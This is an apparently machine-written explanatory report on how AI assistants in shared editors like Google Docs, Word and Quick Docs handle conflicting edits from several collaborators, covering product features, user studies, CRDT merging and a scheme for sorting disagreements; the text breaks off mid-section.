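# AI assistants in shared documents where several people's edits conflict

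## What an assistant in a shared document does, and how edits come to conflict

A shared document is a text that several people can edit over the internet, often at the same time. An AI assistant in a shared document is a system that can read the text and propose or make changes. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to write and revise on instruction. Google and Microsoft, which make the best-known shared-document editors, have added assistants to them, and in November 2026 Amazon announced its own editor, built around an assistant.

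A correction is anything a collaborator (a person who shares the document) does that shows they want the assistant's text to be different, such as deleting a sentence, rewriting it, leaving a comment beside it, or typing an instruction. A writer working alone may give muddled corrections but can say which one they meant. When three people share the document, one may cut what another has just added. Two corrections conflict when no single text, or no single way for the assistant to behave in future, can satisfy both.

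### How a shared editor works

Google Docs is a fair model for the rest. Everyone who opens the document sees the same text, and two people who edit at once see each other's cursors and changes instantly, as CNU's *Understand collaboration basics in Google Drive* explains. (Keystrokes that collide in the same spot are a separate, technical problem, which comes up later with the reading of edits.)

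A collaborator can act on the text in several ways. A direct edit changes the text immediately. A suggestion, which Microsoft Word calls a tracked change, shows the proposed wording until someone accepts or rejects it. In Google's version, added words appear in a new colour and deleted words have a line through them. A comment attaches a remark to the text without changing it.

What a person can do in an ordinary Google file depends on which of four permission levels they have. Viewers can read. Commenters can also comment and make suggestions. Editors can also change the text and, unless the owner switches this off, share the file and change other people's permissions. The owner can do all of this and can't be displaced by an editor. Google's guide to suggestions says the owner decides whether to keep them, but Mount Marty's *Choose what Users can do with a Google Sheets File* (2024), a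 help page for Google's spreadsheet program, says every editor can accept or reject them. So ownership gives control over who has access, but rather little extra control over wording. Permissions also don't depend on expertise, so a company's lawyer and its summer intern may both be editors with the same power to change the liability clause.

A shared document has a version history. According to Google's *Tips to edit and collaborate on files*, owners and editors can open any earlier version, see who edited it, with each person's changes in a different colour, and restore it. The history matters in conflicts because it can show that a phrase was removed on Monday and restored on Tuesday, and who made each change, while the current text shows only what the last person left there.

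### What the assistants do at the end of 2026

On 28 July 2026 Google (2026) announced that Gemini, its AI model, could now work with the comments in a Google Docs file. The requester, the person who asks the assistant for a piece of work, might type "Rewrite the introduction to address Roberta's feedback". Gemini then suggests edits, and the requester reviews them and approves the ones to include. Gemini can also summarise the comment threads, list unresolved issues and draft replies. Android Authority's *Gemini can now read, respond to, and make changes based on comments* (2026) reported, after a partial trial, that Gemini does not post or change anything by itself. Vargas, in *Gemini can now summarize the messiest comment threads in Google Docs*, described the summaries as a briefing for the person editing, "without deciding which reviewer gets the last word".

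Roberta wrote the comment, but someone else requests the rewrite and judges whether it addresses her point. If a second reviewer has contradicted her, the requester can name one of them in the request and leave out the other. The feature also requires edit access, so a reviewer who can only comment cannot use it to see what Gemini would do with their comments.

Microsoft's equivalent in Word is Copilot. Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, introduced a version in April that can turn on tracked changes, write and answer comments, and summarize everything still pending at the top of the document. Microsoft (2026) scheduled these features for general release between early June and early July. The approval step is looser than Google's. According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot changes the document directly by default, and the user can undo the change or go back to an earlier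 version. (That help page also lists comments as unsupported, which the June release makes out of date.) However, when Copilot draws on the requester's own emails, meetings and files through Microsoft's Work IQ system in a shared document, it must first show a preview in the chat panel and wait for the requester to confirm. Microsoft requires this to keep private material from reaching the other collaborators by accident. It is a sensible precaution, but it does not check whether those collaborators agree with the edit.

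Amazon's product is the newest. Thakkar (2026), in *AWS Quick's new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done*, announced Quick Docs on 30 November on behalf of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Its assistant, Quick, has its own cursor, so that people can watch where in the file it is working. It leaves comments, answers them and makes tracked edits. A worker can assign a comment to Quick much as they would to a colleague, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Takes On Microsoft Office With AI-Native Docs, Sheets and Slides*; Quick drafts the change, a person accepts or rejects it, and each edit carries a record of whether a person or an agent made it. ("Agent" is the industry's word for an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.)

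Quick can also act without a request. GeekRadar's *AWS Quick puts an agent inside the document* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a document still lists a customer's contract as one year, although the customer agreed to three on a call. Quick attaches a comment citing notes from the call, and the document's author chooses whether to accept the correction. A teammate's comment can also prompt a proposal. Quick tracks past decisions using a log of each file's changes, which should stop it from repeating advice.

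By April, AWS had already added Quick to Word, with tracked changes and a reviewer's role in the comments (AWS, *Amazon Quick adds Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint extensions and updates the Word extension*, 2026). Quick Docs will not be available until December, and then only as a preview (Chen, *Amazon's AI workspace launches docs, sheets and slides apps*, 2026). Amazon says more than 150,000 of its own employees use the underlying technology each month, but people outside the company have yet to see how it works for a team whose members disagree.

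All three companies rely on a person to check the assistant's work, before or after it appears in the document. This check is good at catching mistakes but much less effective at handling disagreement, because an edit needs only one person's approval and the next editor can reverse it.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose a company is about to launch a product. Ana, the product lead, owns the document for the launch announcement and asks the assistant for a first draft. She shares the draft with Ben, the company's lawyer, and Chloe, a communications writer. Both have editor permission.

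The draft opens with an introductory paragraph, followed by a summary. Ana cuts the summary to 80 words, Chloe changes it to 120, and Ben, who edits it last, expands it to 200. Ben also deletes the draft's description of the product as "the fastest on the market", and Chloe restores it. Each of them has written a new opening paragraph, left it as a suggestion, and prefers it to the others. Ana's begins with what the product does, Ben's with the release date and the countries where it will be on sale, and Chloe's with a customer whose problem it solves. None of them has left a comment explaining their changes.

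Ana now asks the assistant to tidy up the announcement and take everyone's edits into account.

The text on the page is little help in settling the conflict. It has a 200-word summary and describes the product as the fastest on the market only because Ben typed last in one place and Chloe in the other. If they had opened the file in a different order, the text would be different even though their opinions were the same.

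The disagreements also differ in kind. The summary could be any length between 80 and 200 words, but Ben might not think 130 words any better than 80 if he added a set of conditions that has to appear whole. The phrase about speed can only be kept or cut. Facts might settle that disagreement, such as whether the product really is the fastest and whether the company could prove it, but Ben's deletion doesn't show whether he knows those facts or just dislikes boasting. The three openings are each finished, and a blend could easily be worse than any of them. Each person's first choice is clear, but nobody has said which of the others' paragraphs they could accept.

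A designer might want to simplify matters by having the assistant do what the requester wants. Under that rule, Ana's request produces an 80-word summary, but an identically worded request from Ben, with the same edits on the page, would have produced a 200-word one.

### Whom the assistant works for

The rule is tempting because people usually think of an assistant as working for someone. Economics and law call a person on whose behalf an agent acts a principal. For an AI assistant, a principal is also someone whose instructions it should give weight to.

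Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, uses the term "principal" in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, a statement of how the model should behave. The principals are Anthropic itself, operators (businesses that build products on the model) and end users. The chapter *Understanding Principals* assigns each a different treatment and degree of trust, with Anthropic at the top. This order ranks kinds of principal, and Ana, Ben and Chloe are all users, so it does not by itself determine how long the summary should be.

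Not every collaborator has to be a principal. If Ana had let a journalist comment on the draft, the assistant could treat the journalist's remarks as useful information without having to follow them. Ben and Chloe are a harder case. Ana may be the only principal, and her colleagues' edits may just be evidence about what makes a good announcement, which the assistant uses on her behalf. Google's comment feature is more or less built on this assumption. Or all three may be principals, in which case an assistant that drops Ben's edits because Ana would like a shorter text has failed someone it was supposed to work for. Much of what follows depends on which description fits a given team.

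Companies mostly built their assistants around a single principal. The products grew out of chatbots, where one person has one account and holds one conversation, so the question of whom to serve hardly arose. Access to private data gave companies another reason to keep this design. An assistant that can search Ana's mailbox should work for Ana, because otherwise it may accidentally show her correspondence to Ben, which Microsoft's preview is meant to prevent.

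The pattern persists in products designed for teams. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) described Autopilot as a "personal agent", though it has its own account and mailbox and can work with a user's teammates. In Thakkar's account of Quick, a sales lead tags "their agent" to revise a slide while a finance partner asks "their agent" to update a spreadsheet. Two colleagues who disagree could presumably each have an agent edit the same paragraph.

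In *Please Stop Sending Me Google Docs*, Dethlefsen (2026) describes her own experience of using a one-person assistant for group work. She drafted with Claude in a private conversation and moved the draft to Google Docs, where her teammates commented. Then, "depending on the feedback", she copied their remarks back to Claude, asked for another pass and pasted the result into the document. Claude saw only the objections she chose to pass on. She was writing on the blog of Delta, a product in which the whole team talks to the same agent, so her praise for that remedy should be treated with some caution, but many offices will recognize the routine she gave up. With Delta, her colleagues can argue among themselves and send the agent the entire discussion. This removes the go-between, but it also means the agent receives Ben's 200 words and Ana's 80 together. Researchers have begun to study how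 teams behave once they share an assistant in this way.

### This document, and the next one

After each correction, the assistant has to decide what to do to the current document and what, if anything, to apply to later work.

What someone wants in this document may differ from what they want in later ones. Ana may want 80 words because this announcement has to fit in a narrow box on the company's website, in which case the assistant should write a short summary today and draw no lesson from it. Or she may find every summary too long, and would be annoyed to have to tell the assistant again next month. Ben's deletion could mean that nobody has tested this product against its rivals, or that the company should never publish a claim it cannot prove. If Ben and Chloe settle on a wording for this announcement, that doesn't mean they have agreed on a policy for the next one.

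Ana, Ben and Chloe can all see a bad edit on the page and undo it through the version history. If the assistant learns a bad lesson, however, the effect shows up later, perhaps in a document that only one of them ever opens, and the reader may not know where the assistant's odd habit came from.

An assistant can learn in broadly three ways, and how widely it applies a lesson depends on which way it learned it. The simplest is from the current conversation. A language model reads the instructions and text it is given each time it writes, so if Ana says "80 words" and then asks for another version, the model reads her instruction again. This doesn't change the model itself, so a new conversation won't include the instruction unless it was recorded somewhere else.

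Products work around this by storing short notes, called memory entries, and giving them to the model to read before later work. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) began adding memory to Copilot Workspaces, areas that a team shares with the assistant; the saved material includes working preferences, key decisions and recurring instructions. An entry such as "keep launch summaries under 80 words" would be easy to write and delete, but in a shared workspace it might apply to a summary Chloe asks for, even though only Ana wanted the limit. The detailed discussion of memory later in this report covers whose work an entry should affect.

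Retraining changes an assistant most deeply. A developer collects examples of what people asked for, accepted or rejected, and uses them to adjust the numerical settings inside the model that determine how it writes. Google tells participants in Workspace Experiments, its programme for testing new Docs features, that it uses data from the trials to develop its machine learning technologies, and it invites them to mark each output as a good or bad suggestion. One rating from Ana would be a tiny part of such a collection. But if enough people in her position favour short summaries, the developer may end up with a model that writes short summaries for everybody, including lawyers at companies she doesn't know, and no one at those companies could remove the preference by deleting an entry.

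## How teams use a shared AI assistant when they write together

Most research on writing with AI has studied one writer at a time. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) cites a survey of 115 intelligent writing tools, none of which was designed for several people to use together with an AI. The researchers built an editor for this purpose and lent it for a week to 30 people in 14 groups. They presented the results in April at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers. Their study is probably the closest so far to observing three people share an assistant, although most of the groups had only two members and the researchers weren't looking for disagreements.

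### An editor in which anyone could create an agent

The editor looked much like Google Docs, with comments beside the text, but any member of a group could also create AI agents. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed in their profiles. An agent's creator filled in its profile like a CV, with a name, role, skills, expertise and optional notes. The editor also offered four ready-made profiles, including a reviewer and an English teacher, and a general-purpose agent for people who didn't want to create their own. Everyone in the group could see and call every agent and rewrite its profile.

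People could ask an agent for help in a comment by selecting a passage and typing the agent's name and a request. The agent replied in the same thread. They could also write a task, such as checking the grammar of the whole document, and save it to the group's shared list. Anyone could start a saved task with a button. It could also start automatically every five minutes, after two minutes without activity, when someone saved the document, when the last person left, or after several people had edited.

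A saved task covered the whole document. The model picked out passages that seemed relevant and gave each a confidence score. The software dropped any passage that scored below 80% or already had a comment, and the agent commented on the rest. Pressing one button could therefore add comments throughout the document.

No agent could edit the text directly. A person had to insert the suggested wording after the selected passage, replace the passage with it, or copy it for use elsewhere. The researchers wanted to keep people in control, and they knew from earlier studies that co-writers can take edits personally.

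The AI features all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, fast model that OpenAI released in 2024. The 14 groups, 12 pairs and two trios, were mostly students and university staff. Nine groups worked on their own writing projects, and five wrote an essay on AI in daily life. The researchers logged what people did in the editor and interviewed each group afterwards. One trio's activity wasn't logged because of how it opened the editor, so most of the figures below come from the other 13 groups, which include only one trio.

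### Private profiles and shared suggestions

The groups created 39 agents, nearly three per group. Lehmann and colleagues counted only 11 updates to the agents' profiles, 10 of them by the agent's creator. If either member of a pair had been equally likely to make each update, a split that lopsided would occur about six times in a thousand, though this is only a rough guide because one person may have made several of the ten. People also mostly ran tasks they had written themselves, which accounted for about 85% of the 113 times someone started a saved task by hand.

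They were much freer with what the agents produced. The logs contain 152 accepted suggestions, counting those that people copied to the clipboard.

| Where the agent's suggestion appeared | Number accepted | Average time before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| In reply to a comment by the person who accepted it | 88 | 1.9 minutes |
| In reply to a comment by someone else in the group | 48 | 59.6 minutes |
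| In a comment that the agent had started | 16 | 0.7 minutes |

Of the accepted suggestions, 136 answered a human comment, and in 48 of those cases, about a third, the person who accepted the suggestion wasn't the person who had asked. This fits what people said in the interviews, that an agent's reply to one writer's question became a small job for the group, and whoever opened the document next might deal with it. Suggestions waited an hour on average, but a few that sat for most of a day while a partner was away raised that figure.

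In the interviews, all but two of the groups described agents as belonging to whoever had created them. Some people said they could word requests better for an agent they had set up themselves. Others worried that they would come back to find their agent behaving differently. One participant said of a partner, "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda." Even a group that regarded its agents as shared thought the owner should control who could change them. Yet nearly everyone was happy to call a colleague's agent and use its answers.

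Lehmann and colleagues explain this partly by co-writers' respect for whoever knows a text best, and partly by what a profile reveals about its creator's preferences. Another, more practical reason is probably that people can ignore a suggestion they dislike in a comment, but if Chloe rewrites a profile that Ben relies on, she changes every answer he gets from then on.

Suppose Ben sets up an agent to look for claims the company can't prove. Going by these groups, Chloe would probably be willing to use it on her own paragraphs. If it flagged "the fastest on the market", she would be unlikely to edit its profile and might well create her own agent, instructed to favor bold claims. One professor in the study said she was glad to use shared agents but wanted her own if she didn't like them. This avoids conflict between colleagues but leaves their disagreement unresolved, with two agents following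 opposite instructions.

The 48 acceptances are harder to interpret. In 23 of them, the agent's wording replaced the selected passage outright. The published counts don't show who wrote that passage or whether the person who asked was content with the answer. A partner may have been saving a colleague work, or settling a question the colleague still considered open.

### Why people called the agents by hand

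Only 7 of the 67 saved tasks had an automatic trigger. In the interviews, people generally preferred to start an agent themselves, either from a comment or by pressing the button, and two of the 30 imagined giving agents more initiative.

Some of their reasons were about place. A person who selects a sentence and asks about it gets one answer, next to that sentence. Saved tasks produced most of the 376 comments that agents added during the study, when people themselves wrote only 92, and participants complained of feeling swamped. They accepted roughly one suggestion for every 23 comments that agents had started. (The comment total appears to cover all 14 groups and the acceptances only 13, so the true rate may be slightly better.)

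The figures of 136 and 16 mainly compare an answer at the spot where someone was already looking with a batch of comments spread over the document. The gap between them isn't quite a measure of how well automatic triggers work, because a saved task could also scatter comments when a person started it with the button, and the published figures don't separate those comments from the ones that automatic runs produced. An automatic task that wrote one short comment in the right place might have done much better.

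Other reasons concerned timing. An automatic run could finish when nobody was there, and one participant thought a task had failed until he found its results later. Other participants disliked the loss of control. "I really hated the idea of it doing stuff when I was not there," one said, although the agents could only comment.

In one exception, a member of a trio set a task to run when everybody had gone offline, and came back to a summary of what the others had done. The group chose that trigger because it wouldn't interrupt anyone. Before building the editor, Lehmann and colleagues had also asked 16 academic writers when an agent should act unprompted. The writers came up with 29 rules, nine of which amounted to "only when I ask". The other 20 covered moments like the end of a section or half a minute without typing. So writers can think of useful automatic behaviour, but they may not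 still want it after a week of unrequested comments.

*DocuTeam* (2026) describes a system that takes the opposite approach, in which several agents watch a document and respond as it changes. The user does not have to call them or explain the context again, because they infer what matters at the moment from the user's ordinary edits. This is attractive for a single user, but edits from several users can conflict. If Ana cuts the summary to 80 words and Ben later expands it to 200, agents that follow the latest edit would have to reverse course even though neither writer has changed their mind. Automatic tasks also affect everyone who opens the document, unlike a request in a comment, which affects one thread. One of Lehmann's participants foresaw one writer switching off an automatic task that another finds useful.

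### Territory and criticism in ordinary co-writing

People already had the habits they brought to their agents before the agents existed. *Territorial Functioning in Collaborative Writing* (Larsen-Ledet and Korsgaard, 2019) draws on interviews with 32 researchers and students about texts they had written with others, and on the revision histories of some of the documents. *Understanding and Supporting Collaborative Academic Writing as a Fragmented Process* (Larsen-Ledet, 2019), which summarizes the work, describes how the original writer of a passage acquires a "local expertise" in it, which co-writers respect and expect others to respect. Many of them put their changes in a comment instead of the text, so that they didn't touch a colleague's work and the colleague could still refuse. Some also copied text into a private file to work on it undisturbed, and the others then had trouble keeping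 up with what they were doing.

*Why Users Do Not Want to Write Together* (Wang, Tan and Lu, 2017) reports that 30 people in universities and industry were reluctant to edit the same text at the same time, even though their software allowed it. Rank was one reason, since students did not like to change their advisers' words.

People also worry about how an edit will look. *Why "why"?* (Park and Lee, 2023) summarises interviews on this that Birnholtz and Ibara published in 2012. An author could see a heavily edited page as a sign of care or as butchery, and changes seemed harsher because the software displayed them in red. The writers interviewed seldom changed a colleague's text directly, and they tended to explain themselves when they did.

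The following year, *Write Here, Write Now!* by Birnholtz, Steinhardt and Pavese reported an experiment that paired 100 students who had never met. Each student wrote a short essay in Google Docs on whether a photographer owned pictures that a monkey had taken with his camera, then edited their partner's essay. Each pair then wrote a joint summary. The more edits a student made to the partner's essay, the less the partner liked the task, with a correlation of −0.34 (where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). The correlation was weaker, at −0.27, while they wrote together. However, partners whose work was edited more did not like the editor any less.

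Editing may not have spoiled the task, since a student who was bored from the start may have written a poor essay that needed more work. Comments weren't a safe alternative either. When the students worked separately, those who commented more liked their partners less, perhaps because they thought little of what the partners had written. More talk went with more liking only in the joint session.

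Park and Lee tested whether it helps writers when editors explain their edits. They paired 20 writers, who each wrote two essays, with 20 editors. They removed the editor's explanations from one of each writer's essays and told the writers that a different person had edited each one. In a survey, the writers' ratings of the two supposed editors did not differ significantly, except that the one who gave explanations had left about as much comment as the writers wanted. In interviews with 11 of the writers, most preferred the editor who gave reasons, and all 11 thought reasons were important. With 20 writers, the survey could have detected only a large effect, so the interviews are still some evidence that explanations help. But people usually agree that explanations matter when asked, which weakens that evidence.

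This politeness is a problem for an assistant because it changes what people leave in the document. If Ben had been a trainee, he might have written "is this definitely true?" beside the claim about speed instead of deleting it, even though he would have been just as worried. An assistant that treats a deletion as a strong objection and a question as a weak one would be measuring seniority and manners along with opinion. None of these experiments tested whether an edit bothers people less when it comes from an AI. Chloe might mind it less, or she might blame whoever asked for it.

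### A shared agent in the workplace

Evidence from offices is only starting to arrive. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, which Google tried out with more than 20 teams inside a large technology company. The agent had its own account, took part in a team's chats, documents and lists of software bugs, and could act without being called. It produced more than 11,000 responses over five months. In June and July, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

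Writing was only a small part of the agent's work, but the interviews touch on several problems that arise with shared documents. One person compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. The teams had agreed to share it but had not settled who could correct it. In one team, it mistook successive versions of a document for contradictions and left a string of comments asking for corrections. The same person said many developers lost part of a morning to these comments. The agent also misread conversations, offering to arrange a meeting to resolve colleagues' differences when they were enjoying a debate in the chat.

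An assistant designed to detect conflicting edits could flag contradictions that don't reflect a disagreement. An earlier draft and a later one will often contradict each other because the team's thinking has changed, and two people who make different proposals may just be thinking aloud.

People could not tell what had happened to their corrections. One participant told the agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but she had no idea where in its memory the change was stored. When the agent made a mistake that spread through a shared document, the software offered no easy way to isolate and reverse the agent's edits.

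In group chats, the agent's reactions also made people think someone was dealing with a problem, so colleagues who might have helped kept quiet. The same could happen in a document if an agent replies promptly to Ben's objection and Ana assumes somebody has handled it.

Some people did value the agent's initiative. One recalled that it had found a fault in a way no human would have tried, though the same person complained about the mess it made of documents. Several thought an agent should earn its freedom as a new employee does, by starting with small jobs. If they are right, teams' preference for calling agents by hand may be temporary. The teams in Lehmann's study had only a week with the agent, which is a short time to build trust.

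Qadri and colleagues deliberately recruited both enthusiasts and critics, so their interviews can't show how common each reaction was. Of the 17 participants, 11 were software engineers. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, although a separate group of researchers ran and analysed the interviews. The paper is mostly a list of things that went wrong, so there is little sign that the developers' involvement softened its criticism.

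The two studies seem to differ on how people see an agent. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that their groups used agents as tools and did not regard them as fellow writers. The people who worked with Team Agent disagreed among themselves, and one team gave it a name and called it "she". In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025), a study of people developing ideas with several AI agents, participants more often saw the agents as a team of collaborators than as a single tool. The task probably explains some of this, since several points of view are more useful for developing ideas than for correcting punctuation. In Lehmann's study too, getting several points of view was the main reason for wanting more than one agent.

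### How far the findings carry

Lehmann's study did not measure contradictory corrections, which is its main weakness for this report. The researchers sorted the comment threads by who had taken part. In 57 threads, one person asked and an agent answered, with no further replies. In 17, the person went on to refine the answer. A second team member joined in only six, and just four were between humans alone. Most groups also talked in chat programs or on calls, so any disagreements about the text probably happened there, where they were not logged and the agents could not access them.

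Group size also matters. In a pair, if one person asks for a change and the other accepts it, both have contributed to the result. In a group of three, Ana can accept a change Chloe asked for while Ben is away. Neither member of a pair can be outvoted, and there is no third colleague to break a tie. The members of all but one group also already knew each other. Lehmann's team saw no pattern related to hierarchy, but 14 small academic groups would be unlikely to reveal one.

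The study's model was weak by the standards of late 2026. Many complaints concerned its long-winded answers, or opening phrases such as "Sure, here's a draft" that ended up in the text, though the researchers found that one line in an agent's profile was enough to stop these. A current model would choose its passages better, and people would presumably accept more than 16 of the suggestions in comments it had started. But Team Agent, which was in use in 2026, still annoyed people with unwanted comments, so more capable models have not clearly solved the problem. Some participants also disliked an agent acting in their absence, an objection unrelated to the quality of its prose.

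The finding about ownership depends more on the editing software than on the model. People can easily feel possessive of an agent they have created, with a name and a completed CV. If a team shared one general-purpose assistant without a profile, members might instead feel possessive of its memory or standing instructions, or might not feel possessive at all, but nobody has compared the two setups.

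Simulations also won't settle how teams use a shared AI assistant. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used simulated people to study how teams and AI coordinate, which lets researchers vary one thing at a time. The paper acknowledges that researchers need records of real people in longer projects with several participants, partly to check that the simulated people behave realistically. Until such records exist, a team's own past documents are probably better evidence about that team than any published study.

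### What a team should find out first

A team can start by going through the version history of two or three finished documents and noting whose sentences each person changed, and whether they did it directly, as a suggestion or in a comment. If Chloe overwrites text and Ben only asks questions, an assistant that gives more weight to direct edits will favour Chloe regardless of the merits of her case. The history will also show passages that only one person edits. The others may trust that person's expertise or be afraid of them, and the assistant should treat the two cases differently. It's better to ask people about this individually, since a junior colleague may not admit being afraid in a meeting.

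The team should then pick a few disagreements it remembers and work out how each was settled. If they were usually settled by phone, the assistant will see Ben delete a phrase and Chloe restore it, but not the call in which they agreed to keep it. Unless somebody writes the outcome in the document, the assistant will keep treating the question as open.

Teams should also find out whether people mind when they ask the assistant for a suggestion and a colleague accepts it. In Lehmann's groups this happened often, and apparently nobody made much of it. People may mind more when the colleague is a lawyer and the suggestion concerns liability. They are likely to feel more strongly about the assistant's standing instructions, so a team with only one set needs to know who expects to be able to change it and who would be upset if it changed. Otherwise the team can have problems like those in Google's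 trial, where a team administrator could decide whom Team Agent was allowed to message privately, and at least one person who received such messages couldn't remember the team ever agreeing to them.

Letting the assistant act automatically is the easiest habit to test. The team can start by calling the assistant by hand, then let it run one automatic task for a week on an unimportant document and count how many of its comments anyone uses. In Lehmann's study, people used about four in a hundred of the comments that agents started. If the team's share is no higher, it should switch the task off.

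## Working out what each edit means

Before an assistant treats two edits as a disagreement, it should check whether the people who made them had seen each other's changes. For example, Ben may rewrite a sentence offline on a train while Chloe rewrites it at her desk. When Ben's laptop reconnects, the two edits can look like a disagreement even if he and Chloe would have agreed after a minute's conversation. The editing software causes some of these accidental conflicts, and the assistant causes others.

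### How software merges simultaneous edits

Everyone who opens a shared document works on their own copy. Typing changes that copy immediately, and the software then sends the change to the other copies, which may receive several people's changes in different orders. Many editing programs store the text in a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which ensures that any two copies that have received the same changes will match, whatever order the changes arrived in.

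Weidner and Kleppmann (2023), in *The Art of the Fugue*, describe a CRDT for text, Fugue, which works roughly like this:

1. Each character gets a permanent label when someone types it.
2. An insertion records which existing character the new one sits beside, and not its position in the document. It therefore lands in the right place even if someone has just added a paragraph higher up.
3. A deletion hides the character but keeps its label, because somebody else may be inserting text next to it at that moment.
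4. If two people insert text at the same point, the software compares the labels to decide whose goes first. The choice is arbitrary, but every copy makes the same one.

Suppose a draft contains the words "the fastest on the market". Ben, offline, changes "fastest" to "newest", while Chloe changes the same word to "quickest". Both deletions hide the same seven letters, and both insertions remain. Everyone's copy now reads "the newestquickest on the market", or has the two words in the opposite order. The copies match, as the software is meant to ensure, but nobody wanted that text.

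Weidner and Kleppmann found that almost all the methods they surveyed for merging edits could mix up people's typing in some circumstances. In their example, one person adds "eggs" to a shopping list, another adds "bread", and the list then reads "ebrgegasd". Their survey included operational transformation, the family of methods behind Google Docs, in which a central server typically orders the changes and adjusts each one to allow for those before it. Litt, Lim and colleagues note in *Peritext* that existing open-source programs for merging formatted text do not always preserve what users intended.

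A merge can also produce good sentences that don't fit together. If Ben deletes the claim about speed while Chloe adds a closing line beginning "That speed matters because", her line refers to a claim that is gone. *AgentRoom* (2026), a system in which several AI agents write computer code in the same files, merges their work character by character and then checks that the brackets still balance. Prose has no equally quick test, so the assistant has to reread the merged passage. If it finds a run-together word like "newestquickest", it should look in the version history for two overlapping edits before concluding anything about what Ben or Chloe likes.

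### When the assistant reads early and writes late

An assistant spends seconds or minutes composing an edit after it reads the document. Suppose Ana asks it to tidy the summary at 10:00, and Ben adds a condition of sale at 10:01. At 10:02 the assistant replaces the whole paragraph with a version based on the 10:00 text, which removes Ben's condition. Ben could reasonably think that Ana had rejected it.

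Sim, a company whose product lets people and an AI agent edit files together, ran into this problem when it first built the feature. Its agent replaced the entire document each time it produced another piece of a sentence, which wiped out whatever colleagues had just typed. Comparing the agent's text with the live document would not have helped, because a colleague's new sentence would have shown up as a difference to remove. Sim instead gave the agent its own copy, which nobody else edits. The software works out what the agent has changed in that copy and sends only those changes to the shared document, where the CRDT merges them as it would anyone's typing.

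Small edits prevent most accidental deletions, but they don't guarantee that the text makes sense. Sim tested what happens when the agent rewrites the document and deletes a paragraph that a person is editing. The engineers expected the person's words to disappear, but the software attached them to whatever nearby text remained. That is better than losing them, but it could leave Ben's condition about refunds beneath a sentence about delivery.

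Mani argues in *CRDTs Are Not Enough When Your Coworker Is an AI Agent* that merging edits is not enough. Agents don't keep out of a paragraph when a colleague's cursor is in it, as people usually do, and they tend to rewrite whole paragraphs where a person would change a few words. In the editor Mani describes, an agent must have an up-to-date copy before it writes, and must ask permission if someone is working in the section it wants to edit. It then reserves the section for a short time (90 seconds in the example), during which people can't edit it unless they force the agent out. This seems sensible, but Mani gives no measurements, and a slow model's reservation could expire before it finishes.

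A simpler precaution is to read the document again before writing. Google numbers each revision of a document and warns programmers that the document may change after a program reads it and before the program writes to it. A program can ask Google to refuse its edit if anyone has changed the document since the program last read it, or to merge the edit with the newer changes. According to Google's reference page *Class WriteControl*, merging works only for recent revisions, usually those from the last several minutes. Refusal is probably better for an assistant rewriting a paragraph, because it forces the assistant to look at what Ben added. *CoWriter* (2026), a system in which a person and a model write one document together, gives the model the current text whenever the person sends a message or the document changes.

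In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage agents do when they act on information that has since changed. They built ten pairs of tasks in which two agents were likely to interfere with each other. Half were office work, such as calendars and email, and half were repairs to computer servers. When the agents worked at the same time without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. The researchers then had the software notify an agent whenever something it had read changed, so that it could judge whether the change mattered and redo only the affected work. About 95% of runs then succeeded, and in the rest the agent misjudged whether the change was relevant. Unlike a launch announcement, these tasks had answers that could be checked. They were also chosen to produce conflicts, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to how often agents would succeed in ordinary work.

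The agents are arranged in a fixed order, and each can notify only those after it. Otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever, for example if one had to keep the introduction half as long as the summary and the other had to keep the summary half as long as the introduction.

Lyu and colleagues count a run as correct if the result is what the agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order. Suppose Ana's agent cuts the summary to 80 words and Ben's expands it to 200. The summary ends up at 200 words if Ben's agent goes last and 80 if Ana's does, and both results count as correct. Better coordination can prevent results that neither order would produce, but it can't determine how long the summary should be.

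The assistant also needs a record of who changed what and which version they were looking at. Software can easily record much of this. *Collaborative Text Editing with Eg-walker* (2024) presents a merging method that stores a fine-grained editing history, from which a program can rebuild any past version. The reasons for edits are harder to capture. Ink & Switch, a research lab, built an experimental timeline in which an AI model summarises each edit and people can add notes explaining why they made it. After several weeks of use, the lab found the brief summaries more helpful than any of its other ways of displaying changes. But a model can only summarise what changed, so if it also supplies a reason that nobody gave, the record should mark that reason as a guess.

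### Sorting the disagreements that remain

Two edits may still conflict after the accidents have been dealt with. The assistant's next step should then depend on why each person made their change. The table gives a working scheme, with the questions in the order it makes sense to ask them.

| Kind of conflict | Question to ask | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Would one person withdraw the edit after seeing a particular document or test result? | The evidence |
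| Different readers in mind | Are they picturing different people reading the text? | Separate versions, or a decision about who the main reader is |
| Different duties | Would one person have to make this edit even if they preferred the other wording? | The rule behind the duty, and whoever is responsible for applying it |
| Different goals | Do they want the document to achieve different things? | A decision about the document's purpose |
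| Difference of taste | Would each accept that the other's version does the job? | A choice or a compromise |

The assistant should first consider whether an edit concerns a fact, because facts are often easy to check and a team that votes on a factual question can choose the wrong answer. It should consider taste last, because an unexplained edit nearly always looks like a matter of taste. If the assistant has no evidence of why an edit was made, it should record the kind of edit as unknown.

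Asking the editor one question, such as "What would go wrong if the phrase stayed?", will often separate several of these kinds. Ben might answer that the claim is false, that a regulator could fine the company, that business customers don't care about speed, or that the phrase sounds boastful. Each answer matches a different row of the table. He might also give two answers. If he thinks the claim is both false and boastful, a test confirming the claim would remove only his first objection.

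### Three conflicts in the launch announcement

The three versions of the summary in Ana's document, at 80, 120 and 200 words, look like a dispute over length. Suppose the version history shows that Ben kept all of Chloe's 120 words and added 80 words of conditions that the company is legally required to publish. He has expressed no view on length. Ana needs 80 words because the summary has to fit in a box on the website, and Chloe was thinking of an email to customers.

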